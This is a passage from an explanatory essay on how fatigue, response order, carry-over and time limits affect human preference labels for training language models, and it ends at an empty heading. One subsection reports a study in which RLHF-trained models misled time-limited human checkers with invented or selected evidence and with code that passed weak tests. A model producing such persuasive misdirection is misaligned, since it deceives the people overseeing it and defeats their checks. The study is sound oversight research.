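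This is strong evidence against a slow decline over months, but much weaker evidence on whether judgment declines by the end of a long day. The analysis ordered each worker's tasks across their whole time on the job, so the last tenth could include tasks done while fresh in the morning and tasks done while tired in the evening. Averaging them together would hide a drop within each day.

The workers could also leave whenever they liked, which can change who remains in the sample. Hata and colleagues randomly assigned 1,134 people to versions of an image-checking task that required either 96% or 70% accuracy on hidden test questions, and showed some workers their current score. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups, with no significant effect of the required standard. But the standard did affect who stayed. Of the 267 people who faced the 96% standard and could see their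 score, 200 stopped working once they fell below it.

If tired raters leave, average accuracy can stay flat even though many individuals decline. Suppose 100 raters start a shift at 95% accuracy. After two hours, 40 fall to 85% and soon go home, while the other 60 continue at 95%. Once the 40 leave, the average returns to 95%. Hata and colleagues suggest that their workers may have stopped or taken breaks when they felt tired, unlike US Air Force personnel, whose performance deteriorated over long mandatory shifts. A rater with a fixed shift at a data vendor may have less freedom to stop than a worker on Mechanical Turk.

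Dropout can also make raters' preferences seem to change. Imagine that half the raters read slowly and choose the longer response 70% of the time, while the other half skim and choose it 40% of the time. Over the first hundred comparisons, the longer response wins 55% of the time. If only the skimmers reach the two-hundredth comparison before the shift ends, the longer response wins 40% of the time at that point, although nobody has changed their mind. Tracking each rater separately avoids this mistake, but it doesn't show how the raters who left would have judged later items.

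Practice also complicates the comparison. In a study by Hata and colleagues, workers checking answers sped up from 4.5 seconds per item to under 3.4 with no loss of accuracy. A rater who is both more skilled and more tired in the fourth hour may perform as well as in the first. (Experiments with task timers are a better way to learn how speed itself affects choices.) Finally, the items may get harder during the shift, which lowers agreement even among raters who never tire.

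### The parole judges

A long dispute over parole hearings in Israel shows how hard it is to rule out these explanations afterwards. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings that eight experienced judges made over 50 days. The judges heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, spent about six minutes on each, and stopped for a late-morning snack and for lunch. The share of favourable rulings started each session at about 65%, fell almost to zero, and returned to about 65% after the break.

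Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions wear judges down until they fall back on the easier ruling, which leaves the prisoner's situation unchanged. Favourable rulings seemed to take more effort. They took 7.4 minutes on average, compared with 5.2 for unfavourable ones, and the written verdicts were almost twice as long. In the terms used above, the tired judges would be repeating a default answer. Preference labelling has no obvious equivalent to keeping someone in prison, though raters might default to "about the same" or to the response on the left.

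The fatigue explanation works only if late cases resemble early ones. Danziger and colleagues argued that they did, because the order of cases depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, and the judge chose when to take a break without knowing which case came next. Prisoners' criminal records and the severity of their crimes also showed no trend within sessions. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and replied in 2011 that the boards tried to finish one prison's cases before a break and that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. In their data, prisoners without a lawyer succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with one.

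Legal representation can explain only part of the drop. Even if every prisoner heard early had a lawyer and none heard late did, the success rate would fall from 35% to 15%, far less than the observed drop from 65% to almost zero. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they controlled for legal representation, but Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, points out that they did not say whether it remained as large.

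Glöckner then simulated a judge who never tires and hears cases in random order. This judge has a rough time limit for each session and postpones any case that would run over it. Because favourable rulings take longer, the judge postpones them more often. With five minutes left, 46% of the unfavourable cases still fit, but only 12% of the favourable ones do. About 36% of all cases end favourably, so among those that fit, the favourable share is

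(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 13%

The postponed case opens the next session, which raises the share of favourable rulings there. The simulated curve looked much like the real one.

This account works only if the judge can guess roughly how long the next case will take, perhaps from the size of the file. When Glöckner removed that foresight, the decline disappeared. It came back when each ruling was slightly more likely to match the previous one and the analysis left out the last 5% of cases in each session, as Danziger and colleagues had done. Leaving out those cases removes favourable rulings more often than unfavourable ones, because favourable rulings take longer and are more likely to run past the limit.

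Two members of the original team later studied new data from the same parole system. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) analysed 804 rulings, including the final cases of each session. The share of prisoners who won parole fell from about 60% to around 30%. Differences in legal representation did not account for the decline, and tests of Glöckner's predictions gave little sign that time management was the main cause. Case order therefore probably affects rulings, though only about half as much as first reported. The data can't separate the effect of tiredness from that of hunger or mood.

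Accounts of how the cases were ordered still conflict. Danziger and colleagues wrote that the order depended on when lawyers arrived, while people interviewed by their critics said cases were heard prison by prison. Meier and colleagues report that, according to officials, the prison service set the order at random. A labelling platform can avoid this kind of dispute by randomizing the order and recording it.

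### Do strained raters come to prefer comforting answers?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make the most detailed proposal about how fatigue affects preference labels. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, they suggest that raters under sustained psychological strain come to favour responses that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them without conditions and delay advice. The strain could come from the prompts, some of which describe abuse or self-harm, or carry over from other work if the same people label violent material for safety projects.

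Their reasoning draws on two ideas from psychology. People often treat their own mood as information about whatever they are judging, and people in distress look for closeness and reassurance. A rater who needs comfort may therefore score comforting text more highly. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk derive five predictions:

1. The longer raters work with distressing content, the more they prefer unconditional validation.
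2. Models trained on their labels show the pattern most on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on neutral questions.
3. Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on distressing prompts.
4. On those prompts, affected models offer more validation for each suggestion or referral than other models do.
5. When a user hints at suicidal thoughts, affected models tend to offer support instead of a stock refusal.

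Only the first prediction concerns raters directly, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. The others concern the behaviour of finished models, which has many possible causes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk compare their hypothesis with training that makes a model equally warm on every topic. But a company could also deliberately train a model to be especially gentle with distressed users, which would produce much the same pattern. They acknowledge that their planned pilot study can't settle the matter. It compares three versions of Tulu 3, an open model, and the preference ratings for Tulu 3's new comparisons came from another AI model, GPT-4o, rather than from people.

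The direction of the effect is uncertain too. Months of disturbing material might make some raters numb or impatient, so they reward brisk, practical answers instead. Individual raters' labels could help decide between these possibilities. If the hypothesis is right, preferences should drift during a session, especially after a run of distressing prompts, and raters who share conditions should drift together. A shared drift would survive averaging, so a reward model could learn it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept that if preferences proved stable after allowing for changes in topic, model version and instructions, that would count against the hypothesis.

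Nobody appears to have tested whether strain changes how preference raters judge. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that they have no direct evidence that it does, and that public evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. There is little more evidence on other kinds of fatigue. The studies of tweets, images and parole cases did not involve choosing between two model responses, and the three-day repeat test compared separate days rather than the start and end of a shift. Public preference datasets often include timestamps, but they identify the rater less reliably and usually omit breaks, workload and what the rater had read beforehand. Without rater identities, outsiders can't tell when one person's session begins and ends.

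## Does the order of items and answers change the choice?

The order of the two responses and the order of the items can both affect a preference label. Raters may favour the response in a particular place, such as the left side or the top of the screen (a position effect). The items a rater has just judged may also influence the next judgment (a carry-over effect). Human studies of position effects have reached conflicting conclusions, mostly because they measured different things. The evidence on carry-over effects is more consistent, but it comes from other kinds of labelling.

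### Why an uneven split proves little

Suppose the left response wins 73% of the comparisons in a dataset. Adding a position effect to the Bradley-Terry model gives

P(rater picks the left response) = σ(d + b)

where d is how much better the left response is and b is the pull of the left side. A share of 73% means that d + b is about 1. The left responses could be a full point better with no position effect, or 0.4 points better with a pull of 0.6, as in the necklace example. More labels would not separate the two parts.

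Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had this problem with the preference labels they collected for the HelpSteer2 dataset. Three to five raters judged most pairs, and the researchers combined their labels. Response 2 won 41.6% of the comparisons and Response 1 won 36.5%, with no overall preference in the rest. Chance probably doesn't explain the gap, because Response 2 won about 53% of the 7,118 pairs with a winner, with a sampling error of only about one percentage point either way. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that raters may favour whatever they read last. If position explains the whole gap, b is about 0.13 points in favour of Response 2.

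The raters had also scored each response for helpfulness before choosing between them. Response 2 scored higher in 39.3% of pairs and Response 1 in 33.9%, a gap about as large as the one in preferences. Because the raters scored responses one at a time, this seems to favour the explanation about stronger models, though they had both responses in front of them in the same order, so a fresher impression of Response 2 could also have raised its score. Most of the gap in preferences came from choices of "slightly better" (18.5% for Response 2 and 14.8% for Response 1). Either a weak position effect or a small difference in quality would tip close decisions like these.

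Raters can choose one position more often simply because the correct answer is usually there. In *PerSo* (2026), a benchmark about persuasion, the human annotators mostly saw items with the correct answer second, so the paper warns against using their choices to measure position bias. If the correct answer comes second 70% of the time and raters are right 90% of the time, they will choose the second answer 66% of the time without any position effect.

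An even split between first and second responses can also mislead. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people preferred the second response almost exactly 50% of the time in a dataset of 27,734 entries with randomised positions. Sampling error at that size is only about 0.6 points, so this would be strong evidence against an overall lean to one side if the positions were shuffled before people chose. Shuffling the labels afterwards, for example to prepare them for AI judges, would produce a 50% split however biased the raters were.

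### Showing the same pair both ways round

A better test shows a rater the same pair twice, with the responses swapped the second time. A consistent rater picks the same response both times. An inconsistent one picks the same slot both times, either because of position or by chance. Chance makes the two slots equally likely to win twice, while a position effect favours one of them. If the two choices are independent,

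(share picking the first slot twice) / (share picking the second slot twice) = e^(2b)

The quality difference d cancels out, so the formula works for a mixture of easy and hard pairs as long as b is the same for all of them. In the necklace example, the short response wins 73% of the time on the left and 45% on the right. The rater picks the left slot twice in 40% of cases (0.73 × 0.55) and the right slot twice in 12% (0.27 × 0.45). The ratio is about 3.3, from which the formula recovers the pull of 0.6.

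The test needs the share of comparisons in which a judge chose the first slot in both orders and the share in which it chose the second slot in both. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) reports 15.0% and 4.2% for AI judges. If every judge leaned toward the first slot by the same amount, b would be about 0.64.

For *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) recruited 75 experienced Mechanical Turk workers and divided them into 25 groups of three. Each group judged 15 pairs of answers to one question, with each pair shown in both orders. A rater could choose the first answer both times or the second answer both times, and for people the paper reports only the larger of these two shares. It averaged 20% of pairs, compared with about 25% expected from random clicking.

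Chance alone could account for the 20%. A rater who sees each pair in both orders and favours one answer 72% of the time, regardless of its position, will pick the first slot twice in 20% of pairs and the second slot twice in another 20%. There was no position effect if the unreported share was also 20%, but if it was 5%, the pull was about 0.7 points, stronger than in the necklace example. Koo and colleagues conclude that people are less biased than AI judges on average, but the larger share alone is a poor way to compare their order bias. GPT-4's larger share was 17%, below the human 20%, but its other share was only 6%, so it favoured the first slot by almost three to one.

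Raters were told to open answer A and then answer B, so position was also tied to reading order. Each pair and its reversed copy appeared in the same set of 30 questions. Some raters may have recognised a pair and repeated their earlier choice, which would make the position effect look smaller.

Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) used swapped pairs on a larger scale in *PARIKSHA*, which compared 30 models in ten Indian languages. They showed each model equally often as response A and response B, so that stronger models could not fill one position. Raters did not particularly favour either position. The researchers also repeated about 10% of the pairs, nearly 2,000 in all, with the responses swapped, and the verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average.

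Each verdict was the majority vote of three people, which hides much of the inconsistency of individuals. If we ignore ties and treat all pairs as equally hard, a panel repeats its verdict 90% of the time when each member favours the same response 86% of the time. One such person would repeat their choice only about 76% of the time. However, voting would strengthen a position effect that the raters share. When two responses are equally good, the skimming rater picks the left one 65% of the time, and a panel of three such raters would pick it 71% of the time.

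The result is therefore good evidence that position rarely decided the verdict in this study. But many of the pairs were probably easy to judge, because the models ranged from GPT-4o, among the best in most of the languages, to Llama 2 7B, consistently near the bottom. Few raters would choose a much worse answer because of its place on the screen. Two responses from the same model are usually closer in quality, so position could affect the choice more often.

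The three human results are also compatible with one another. When every pair appears in both orders, the gap between the two slots' win rates equals the share of pairs in which one slot wins both times minus the share in which the other does. A position effect could therefore produce the whole 5.1-point gap in HelpSteer2-Preference while changing only about 5% of verdicts after a swap, which is consistent with the change of up to 10% in PARIKSHA. The 20% from Koo and colleagues is compatible with anything from no effect to a large one. Together, these studies suggest that position has a small effect on most human choices, but they don't rule out a larger effect on close pairs.

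### Why would raters favour one slot?

The likely causes of an order effect favour different responses. If people remember the last thing they read more vividly, they should favour the second response. But they may also expect the best option to come first. In *Grounded Copilot* (2022), a study of programmers using an AI coding assistant, one participant assumed that the suggestions were ranked and that the top one was closest to what they wanted. That assumption is reasonable in a product that ranks its suggestions, but a rater could wrongly apply it to a blind comparison.

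Raters may also choose the first option to save effort. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that shows programmers two code completions, one above the other, while they work. Tab accepts the top one and shift+tab the bottom one. Someone in a hurry can accept the top completion as soon as it looks good enough. Chi and colleagues randomised the order to remove this bias from their rankings. The median time to vote was seven seconds, which they take as a sign that users considered both completions. But half the votes were faster than that, and a user could spend seven seconds on the top completion alone.

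*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) reused these votes but kept only those where the user accepted the second completion, because users may accept the first without comparing. How well this filter works depends on what the hurried users did. If 20% of users always took the first completion unread and the rest preferred the better one 60% of the time, then with random positions the better completion would win 58% of all votes and 60% of the filtered ones, so the filter would help.

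In another scenario, everyone reads both completions but has a bias of 0.6 points toward the top one. A completion that would win 60% of the time without this bias gets 59% of all votes and 63% of the filtered ones. The filter exaggerates the difference here because the better completion wins from the bottom position more often than the worse one does. Data on how long users looked at each completion would help show which scenario is closer to the truth.

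### How one item can affect the next

Psychologists distinguish two ways in which an earlier item can change a judgment. A contrast effect moves the judgment away from the earlier item, so a fair answer looks worse after an excellent one. An assimilation effect moves the judgment toward the earlier item, so the fair answer looks better. A third possible effect, alternation, comes from the rater's expectations about the labels. A rater who thinks that about half the answers should pass may feel that a fail is due after several passes. This is a form of the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a coin is more likely to land on tails after a run of heads.

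Suppose a rater scores six responses out of 10 and passes any that get at least 5. The scores below are invented:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score if judged alone | 9 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Score with contrast | 9 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Score with assimilation | 9 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Label with contrast | pass | fail | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Label with assimilation | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
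| Label with alternation | pass | fail | pass | fail | pass | fail |

Assimilation makes neighbouring labels more alike. Contrast and alternation both make them differ, and in this example they give the same labels until the sixth response. A rater affected by contrast passes the sixth response because the fifth was average and doesn't make it look worse by comparison, while a rater who expects labels to alternate fails it because they just passed the fifth.

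Researchers can look at borderline items that follow a pass to tell contrast from alternation. If raters are harsher after an excellent item than after one that barely passed, the cause is probably contrast. If they are equally harsh after both, and harsher still after several passes in a row, alternation is more likely. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) describes another possibility from research on hiring, that evaluators grade a candidate more harshly to make up for having been generous to earlier ones. Detecting this requires independent scores for the earlier items, to show whether the evaluator was generous.

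Whether contrast or assimilation occurs may depend on how closely the items seem to belong together. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), people looked at text with each word marked for its importance to a model, then rated how important one word was. Neighbouring words could affect the rating in either direction, and contrast could turn into assimilation when the word formed a familiar phrase with the word to its left. A rater's judgments might likewise become more similar for two turns from one conversation and more different for two unrelated prompts, but this is a guess, because the words in the study appeared side by side instead of one after another.

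### Successive labels in crowd data

The most detailed evidence comes from Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*. They tested whether a person's previous label helps to predict the present one:

label = β0 + β1 × previous label + β2 × expert label + noise

The expert label accounts for the item itself, so β1 should be zero if people judge each item separately. A positive β1 points to assimilation, or to anchoring, in which people start from their last score and adjust it. A negative β1 points to contrast or alternation, which cannot be distinguished using this equation.

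Mathur and colleagues found negative values of β1 in two tasks with two possible answers. In one, raters judged whether one sentence followed from another, and in the other, they judged which of two events happened first. Among raters who agreed with the experts at least 60% of the time, β1 was −0.17 for the sentences and −0.57 for the events. The second value is fairly large, since it means that a rater who would otherwise be evenly split would give a label 43% of the time right after using it and 57% right after using the other one.

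These results were statistically significant, but not when the analysis included everyone. Some people had given the same label to every item, which hides any tendency to alternate. The tests may also overstate the certainty of the results, because all ten people who labelled a batch saw it in the same order. Two confusing items in a row could mislead all ten in the same way, and the expert labels would not fully account for this.

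The effect went the other way when people scored machine translations on a 100-point slider. Among the most reliable workers, a previous score one standard deviation higher raised the next score by 0.03 standard deviations. Among workers whose scores failed the quality checks, it raised the next score by 0.19. A slider has no obvious units, so people may use their last score as a reference point. Among the reliable workers, the effect shrank from 0.044 in the first third of a batch to 0.015 in the last third. Fatigue would be more likely to increase the effect. Mathur and colleagues suggest that people were still settling on a scale early in the batch.

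The small estimated effect of 0.03 is probably too low. Mathur and colleagues had no expert scores for the translations, so they used the average score of at least 15 workers instead. Those workers had seen the translations in the same order, so the average already contained any sequence effect they shared. A simpler comparison gave a larger result. Translations that followed a high-scoring one received scores 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low-scoring one. When 15 workers' scores were averaged, the gap was still 0.12.

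Averaging the workers' scores removed only about a third of the gap because every worker saw the items in the same order. The translation systems' average scores should still be roughly fair, because each system's output appeared after good and bad translations at random. But the scores of individual translations stay biased, and a model trained on them would learn from that bias. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order, so that the order effects vary between workers and averaging can reduce them.

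When people rated news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were, the previous headline had no clear effect on their ratings. They gave six other ratings between one rating of an emotion and the next, which may have weakened the previous headline's influence. With only 1,000 ratings per emotion, the test could also have missed a small effect.

In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one rater reported feeling more sensitive to objectivity after scoring several highly subjective texts in a row, and tending to give the next texts lower subjectivity scores. Each rater had a different random order, so such contrast effects would appear as disagreement between raters. The paper suggests that they explain some of that disagreement, though one rater's impression can't establish how much.

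The same paper cites order effects that Beck and colleagues reported in 2024 in labels for hate speech and offensive language. Raters may label a text differently later in a sequence because of the item just before it, but they may also have become used to offensive language, grown tired, or learned where the boundary lies. Researchers can separate carry-over from these gradual changes by randomising the order and including both the item's position and the previous item in the analysis. If only position matters, the cause is something that builds up over the session.

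### What could carry over between pairs?

None of these tasks asked people to choose the better of two model responses, so the results may not transfer directly. For example, contrast with an earlier pair shifts the rater's view of both new responses in the same direction, so its effect should often cancel out, as the effect of strictness does.

Carry-over could still affect the choice by changing what the rater pays attention to. A rater who has just caught a false statement may check the next pair more closely for errors and give less weight to style. One who has just read several long-winded responses may welcome a short one. In both cases, the earlier responses change how much a quality counts, which can favour one response in the next pair over the other.

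Contrast can also occur within a pair, because the rater usually reads one response before the other. A fair response looks worse after an excellent one and better after a poor one. This would exaggerate the difference between the responses without favouring either position, so a swap test would not reveal it as a position effect, but it might turn some judgments of "slightly better" into "much better".

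Alternation seems the most likely to carry over to preference labels. The event task, which had the largest negative β1, also asked people to choose between two options. A rater who has picked the left response four times in a row may start to feel that the right one is due. If the platform randomises which response appears on the left, developers could test for this without expert labels by comparing how often each rater picks left after a left choice and after a right choice. Randomising makes the better response equally likely to be on the left whatever the rater chose last time. Alternation would make the first figure lower than the second, while a lasting preference for one side would affect both equally.

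## What does a time limit do to a rater's choice?

Many raters work under time limits. In 2023, six contract workers on Google projects told Bloomberg that their workload had grown and their tasks had become more complex. Some of the work was checking answers from Bard, the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini. OSnews' *Google's AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they're overworked* quotes the Bloomberg report, which cites documents with deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. The answers covered subjects from medication doses to state laws. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* describes a later Guardian report on raters whom the contractor GlobalLogic hired to work on Google's AI. One of them felt pressure to work faster while handling answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer.

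Google told the Guardian that raters' feedback helps to measure how well its systems work but does not "directly impact our algorithms or models". In that reply, Google did not address the workers' account of the pace. If Google is right, hurried judgments would distort its measurements of its models more than they would distort the models' training. The workers' accounts and the documents show that some raters had short deadlines, but not how the deadlines changed their judgments.

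### How evidence builds up to a choice

Psychologists have a standard account of how people trade speed against accuracy. The drift-diffusion model treats a choice between two responses as a running tally of evidence:

1. The tally starts at zero once the rater has taken in both responses.
2. It rises when the rater notices something in favour of response A and falls when they notice something in favour of response B. On average it moves at a rate v, the difference in value between the two responses, but random noise also pushes it up and down.
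3. The rater picks A if the tally reaches a boundary at +a, and B if it first reaches −a.

A cautious rater has a high boundary and waits for more evidence. A hurried rater has a low one, so a short run of noise can settle the matter. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the two formulas that follow from this picture:

P(rater picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

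average decision time = a × tanh(av) / v

The function tanh is S-shaped and runs from −1 to 1. The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a score difference of 2av. A reward model trained only on choices learns only the product of a response's value and the raters' caution, so it can't separate the two.

Suppose v is 0.5. With a boundary of 1, the rater picks the better response 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 1 point. If a timer makes the rater lower the boundary to 0.5, they pick the better response 62% of the time, and the score difference falls to 0.5. The average decision time falls from 0.92 to 0.24, in arbitrary units. A rater who instead weighs the evidence until a fixed deadline of 0.25, then picks whichever response is ahead, is about as accurate, at 60%.

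Faster choices save less time than they seem to. By the usual margin of error, it takes about 14 labels to distinguish the cautious rater's 73% share from 50%, and about 60 to distinguish the hurried rater's 62% share. The hurried rater needs roughly four times as many labels but spends roughly a quarter as long deciding on each, so the total decision time is about the same. But the rater also has to read every pair. If the units are minutes and reading takes two minutes per pair, the cautious rater's 14 labels take 41 minutes and the hurried rater's 60 take two and a quarter hours. Hurrying saves time overall only if it also shortens the reading, which has drawbacks of its own.

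### When does hurry change the ranking?

If every rater halves the boundary on every pair, all the score differences halve but the responses stay in the same order. The smaller differences still change the language model's training. With β at 0.1, a response that led by 0.3 points now leads by 0.15, which multiplies its odds by about 4.5 instead of 20. A developer who noticed could undo this by halving β.

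Time pressure can change which response the reward model scores higher if it affects some comparisons more than others. Suppose raters value accuracy at 0.5 and tidy formatting at 0.3, and judge accuracy mainly on long technical pairs and formatting mainly on short ones. If the boundary, the amount of evidence raters need before they choose, is 1 for every pair, the reward model learns to give 1 point for accuracy and 0.6 for formatting. It then scores a plain but accurate response 0.4 points above a tidy but inaccurate one. If raters halve the boundary on the long pairs only, accuracy earns just 0.5 points, and the tidy, inaccurate response scores 0.1 points higher. A single time limit for all tasks could easily have this effect, since it leaves plenty of time for the short pairs and too little for the long ones.

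Leaving text unread can reverse a rater's preference between two responses. For example, a long response might have an important warning in its last paragraph. A rater who reads all of it prefers it to a shorter rival, with v at 0.5, and picks it 73% of the time. A rater who stops halfway sees only a slow introduction, so v becomes −0.2. This rater picks the long response 45% of the time with a boundary of 0.5, and 40% of the time with a boundary of 1. Thinking longer about a half-read response makes the wrong choice more likely, because the part the rater has read favours the shorter response.

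The error could also favour the long response. If its last paragraph contains a false claim instead of a useful warning, a rater who stops early will miss it. The drift-diffusion model can't predict which error is more common, because that depends on what raters skip and what the skipped text contains.

### What do raters leave unread?

De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded how people read during ordinary preference labelling. They recruited 300 people through Prolific to judge 1,000 pairs from the "helpful" part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Each person judged ten pairs, and three people judged each pair. The researchers tracked reading with the mouse instead of eye-tracking cameras. All the text on the screen was blurred, and raters moved the cursor over the words to reveal them. Earlier experiments had found that this method gives results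 similar to eye tracking, though some participants in a pilot complained that it slowed them down.

Raters seldom skipped the beginning of a response but skipped increasingly more towards the end. On average they missed 21.7 words of the response they rejected and 15.6 words of the one they chose, although the rejected responses were slightly shorter. De Langis and colleagues suggest that raters recognise a poor response early and stop reading. Stopping early could also cause the rejection, because the rater may not see the best part of the response. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by moving a useful paragraph from the end of a response to the beginning and checking whether raters choose that response more often.

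Raters who covered more of the text did not clearly agree more often. Pairs who agreed had covered 58% of the words on average, and pairs who disagreed had covered 57%. Even careful readers would cover well below 100%, because nobody lingers on every "a" and "the". This is only weak evidence that skimming is harmless, because raters who all skip the same last paragraph can still agree.

Raters re-read something in 54% of trials, and re-reading was more common among those who agreed. After re-reading, raters usually finished on the response they then chose, perhaps as a final check. A strict timer might prevent that check. But raters who re-read may simply be more careful, so the link with agreement doesn't show that re-reading improves a label.

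These raters had no strict deadline and read fairly short texts. The researchers left out the longest tenth of the items, and no response was longer than 338 words, so even the 356-word answer about necklaces would have been too long. Raters spent about a third of a second per word. At that pace, reading both necklace responses in full would take more than two minutes, leaving less than a minute of a three-minute deadline to check facts and decide. People probably read faster without the blur.

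### Experiments that limited the time

The best evidence on time limits comes from relevance judgments, in which people decide whether a document answers a search query. *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues, 2016) compared crowd workers under several time limits with workers who had none. Agreement with expert judgments was higher with a limit than without one, and highest when workers had 25 to 30 seconds per document.

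*Time-Limits and Summaries for Faster Relevance Assessing* (2019) reports an experiment in which 60 participants had 15, 30 or 60 seconds to judge relevance from either a full document or a short summary. Even the 15-second limit did not significantly reduce the quality of their judgments. An experiment of this size could miss a small loss in quality, but a large one is unlikely. Participants liked summaries with a 60-second limit best, and summaries saved as much time as strict limits did.

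Both results are evidence that time pressure doesn't always make labels worse. A limit may help crowd workers concentrate, or discourage them from multitasking. The drift-diffusion model also predicts little harm when most items are easy. Halving the boundary from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of a correct choice from nearly 100% to 98% when v is 4, but from 73% to 62% when v is 0.5. A rater can often tell from a headline and a few sentences that a document is irrelevant to a query. Choosing between two fluent responses to the same prompt is usually much harder, and a mistake in one may take minutes to find.

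*Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024) tested limits on how long crowd workers could look at a picture before naming the breed of dog in it. Accuracy stayed good compared with that of CIFAR-10H workers, who had no limit, although the two groups labelled different pictures. The researchers also combined the answers of three to six workers and kept a label only when at least two-thirds agreed, which largely made up for individual mistakes under the limit. Part of the gain may come from dropping difficult pictures, on which workers are least likely to agree. Workers also seemed to prefer shorter limits.

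Combining raters' answers works well when the time limit only adds noise. In the example with v at 0.5, the majority of five hurried raters picks the better response 72% of the time, almost as often as one unhurried rater. But voting strengthens a shared error, as it does with position effects. If all five skip the same paragraph and each picks the better response 45% of the time, their majority picks it only 41% of the time.

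Records of how long people chose to take are a poor substitute for experiments. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015) studied workers who matched names in a text to entries in a database. Slower workers were more accurate on some items and less accurate on others, and on the rest accuracy was unrelated to time. "Switzerland" is easy to match at a glance, for example, while "Southern Avenue" needs some checking. In the simplest drift-diffusion model, one rater's quick and slow choices on the same item are equally likely to be right. Accuracy can still fall with response time across a group if people who know the answer reply at once and the others spend a long time before guessing. Giving the slower people less time wouldn't make them more accurate.

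### Raters who had three minutes to check an answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people limited time to check the work of two small language models, before and after the models were trained on human feedback or a stand-in for it. On the reading task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was right, with the help of a model's argument for one of them. On the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests.

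Training made the models more convincing but not much more accurate. On the reading task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one of the task's two reward models. On the programming task, it rose from 30% to 48%. The trained reading model invented or selected evidence more persuasively. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow but passed the simple tests people tended to write.

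Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limits, so their experiment can't show how much the limits contributed. The limits were the same before and after training, so the rise came from the models' outputs. Low boundaries alone could not explain a 65% acceptance rate for wrong answers, because in the drift-diffusion model they push choices towards 50% but not past it. The arguments must have moved the evidence in the wrong direction, or people must have leaned towards accepting from the start.

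More time might still have helped a great deal on the reading task. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (about 3,700 words), which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. Raters with three minutes had to rely on the model's quotations and whatever they could find by searching. The correct answers came from people who had no time limit. Running the same test with limits of three, ten and thirty minutes would show whether trained models still mislead people who have time to check.

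### Can response times show how strong a preference is?

Several recent methods treat the time a rater takes as extra information. In the drift-diffusion model, raters choose faster when the difference in value between the responses, v, is larger. Time is most useful when nearly everyone would choose the same response. With a boundary of 1, raters pick the better response 98.2% of the time if v is 2 and 99.8% of the time if v is 3. Distinguishing those two shares takes hundreds of labels, but the average decision times, 0.48 and 0.33, differ much more.

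When the boundary is 1, the average choice (counting A as +1 and B as −1) divided by the average decision time equals v, and Sawarni and colleagues build their method on this fact. A typical dataset has only one label per pair, so they have to estimate the average time for a pair from other pairs, and those estimates contain errors. They therefore designed a training objective in which small timing errors have only a second-order effect, so an error one-tenth as large has about a hundredth of the effect. For simple reward functions, they prove that the method needs far fewer labels than learning from choices alone when preferences are strong. It also did better in tests on synthetic data and on preferences between images.

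Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use response times to deal with raters who disagree. Suppose three raters in four mildly prefer A, with v at 0.5, and the fourth strongly prefers B, with v at −2. On average the group prefers B by 0.125. But with a boundary of 1, A wins 55% of the choices, because a choice shows which option a rater prefers and little about how strongly. The fourth rater's stronger preference is visible in the response times, since this rater decides in about half the time the others take.

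Echenique and colleagues' method multiplies each choice by a weight that depends on how long it took. With a boundary of 1, a choice made after 0.2 units of time has a weight of 4, and a choice made after a full unit has a weight of 0.16. They prove that these weighted choices average out to the group's true average preference, even if each anonymous rater supplies just one label. The method estimates the boundary from the response times, but the boundary must be the same for everyone. They acknowledge that caution may vary between raters and over time.

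A separate question is whether a group's average strength of feeling should decide the matter. A project that takes the authority view of a rater's job might prefer to count each person once, as an election does.

Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller sum of money today and a larger sum later. Their estimate of the average preference was within about 4 degrees of the target direction, compared with 6 or 7 degrees when using choices alone. This improvement is modest, and the task takes almost no time to read. The target was the average of separate estimates of each person's preferences, based on their choices. Those estimates mix strength of preference with caution, so we can't tell from this test whether the method works when raters differ in caution.

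### Timers and slow readers

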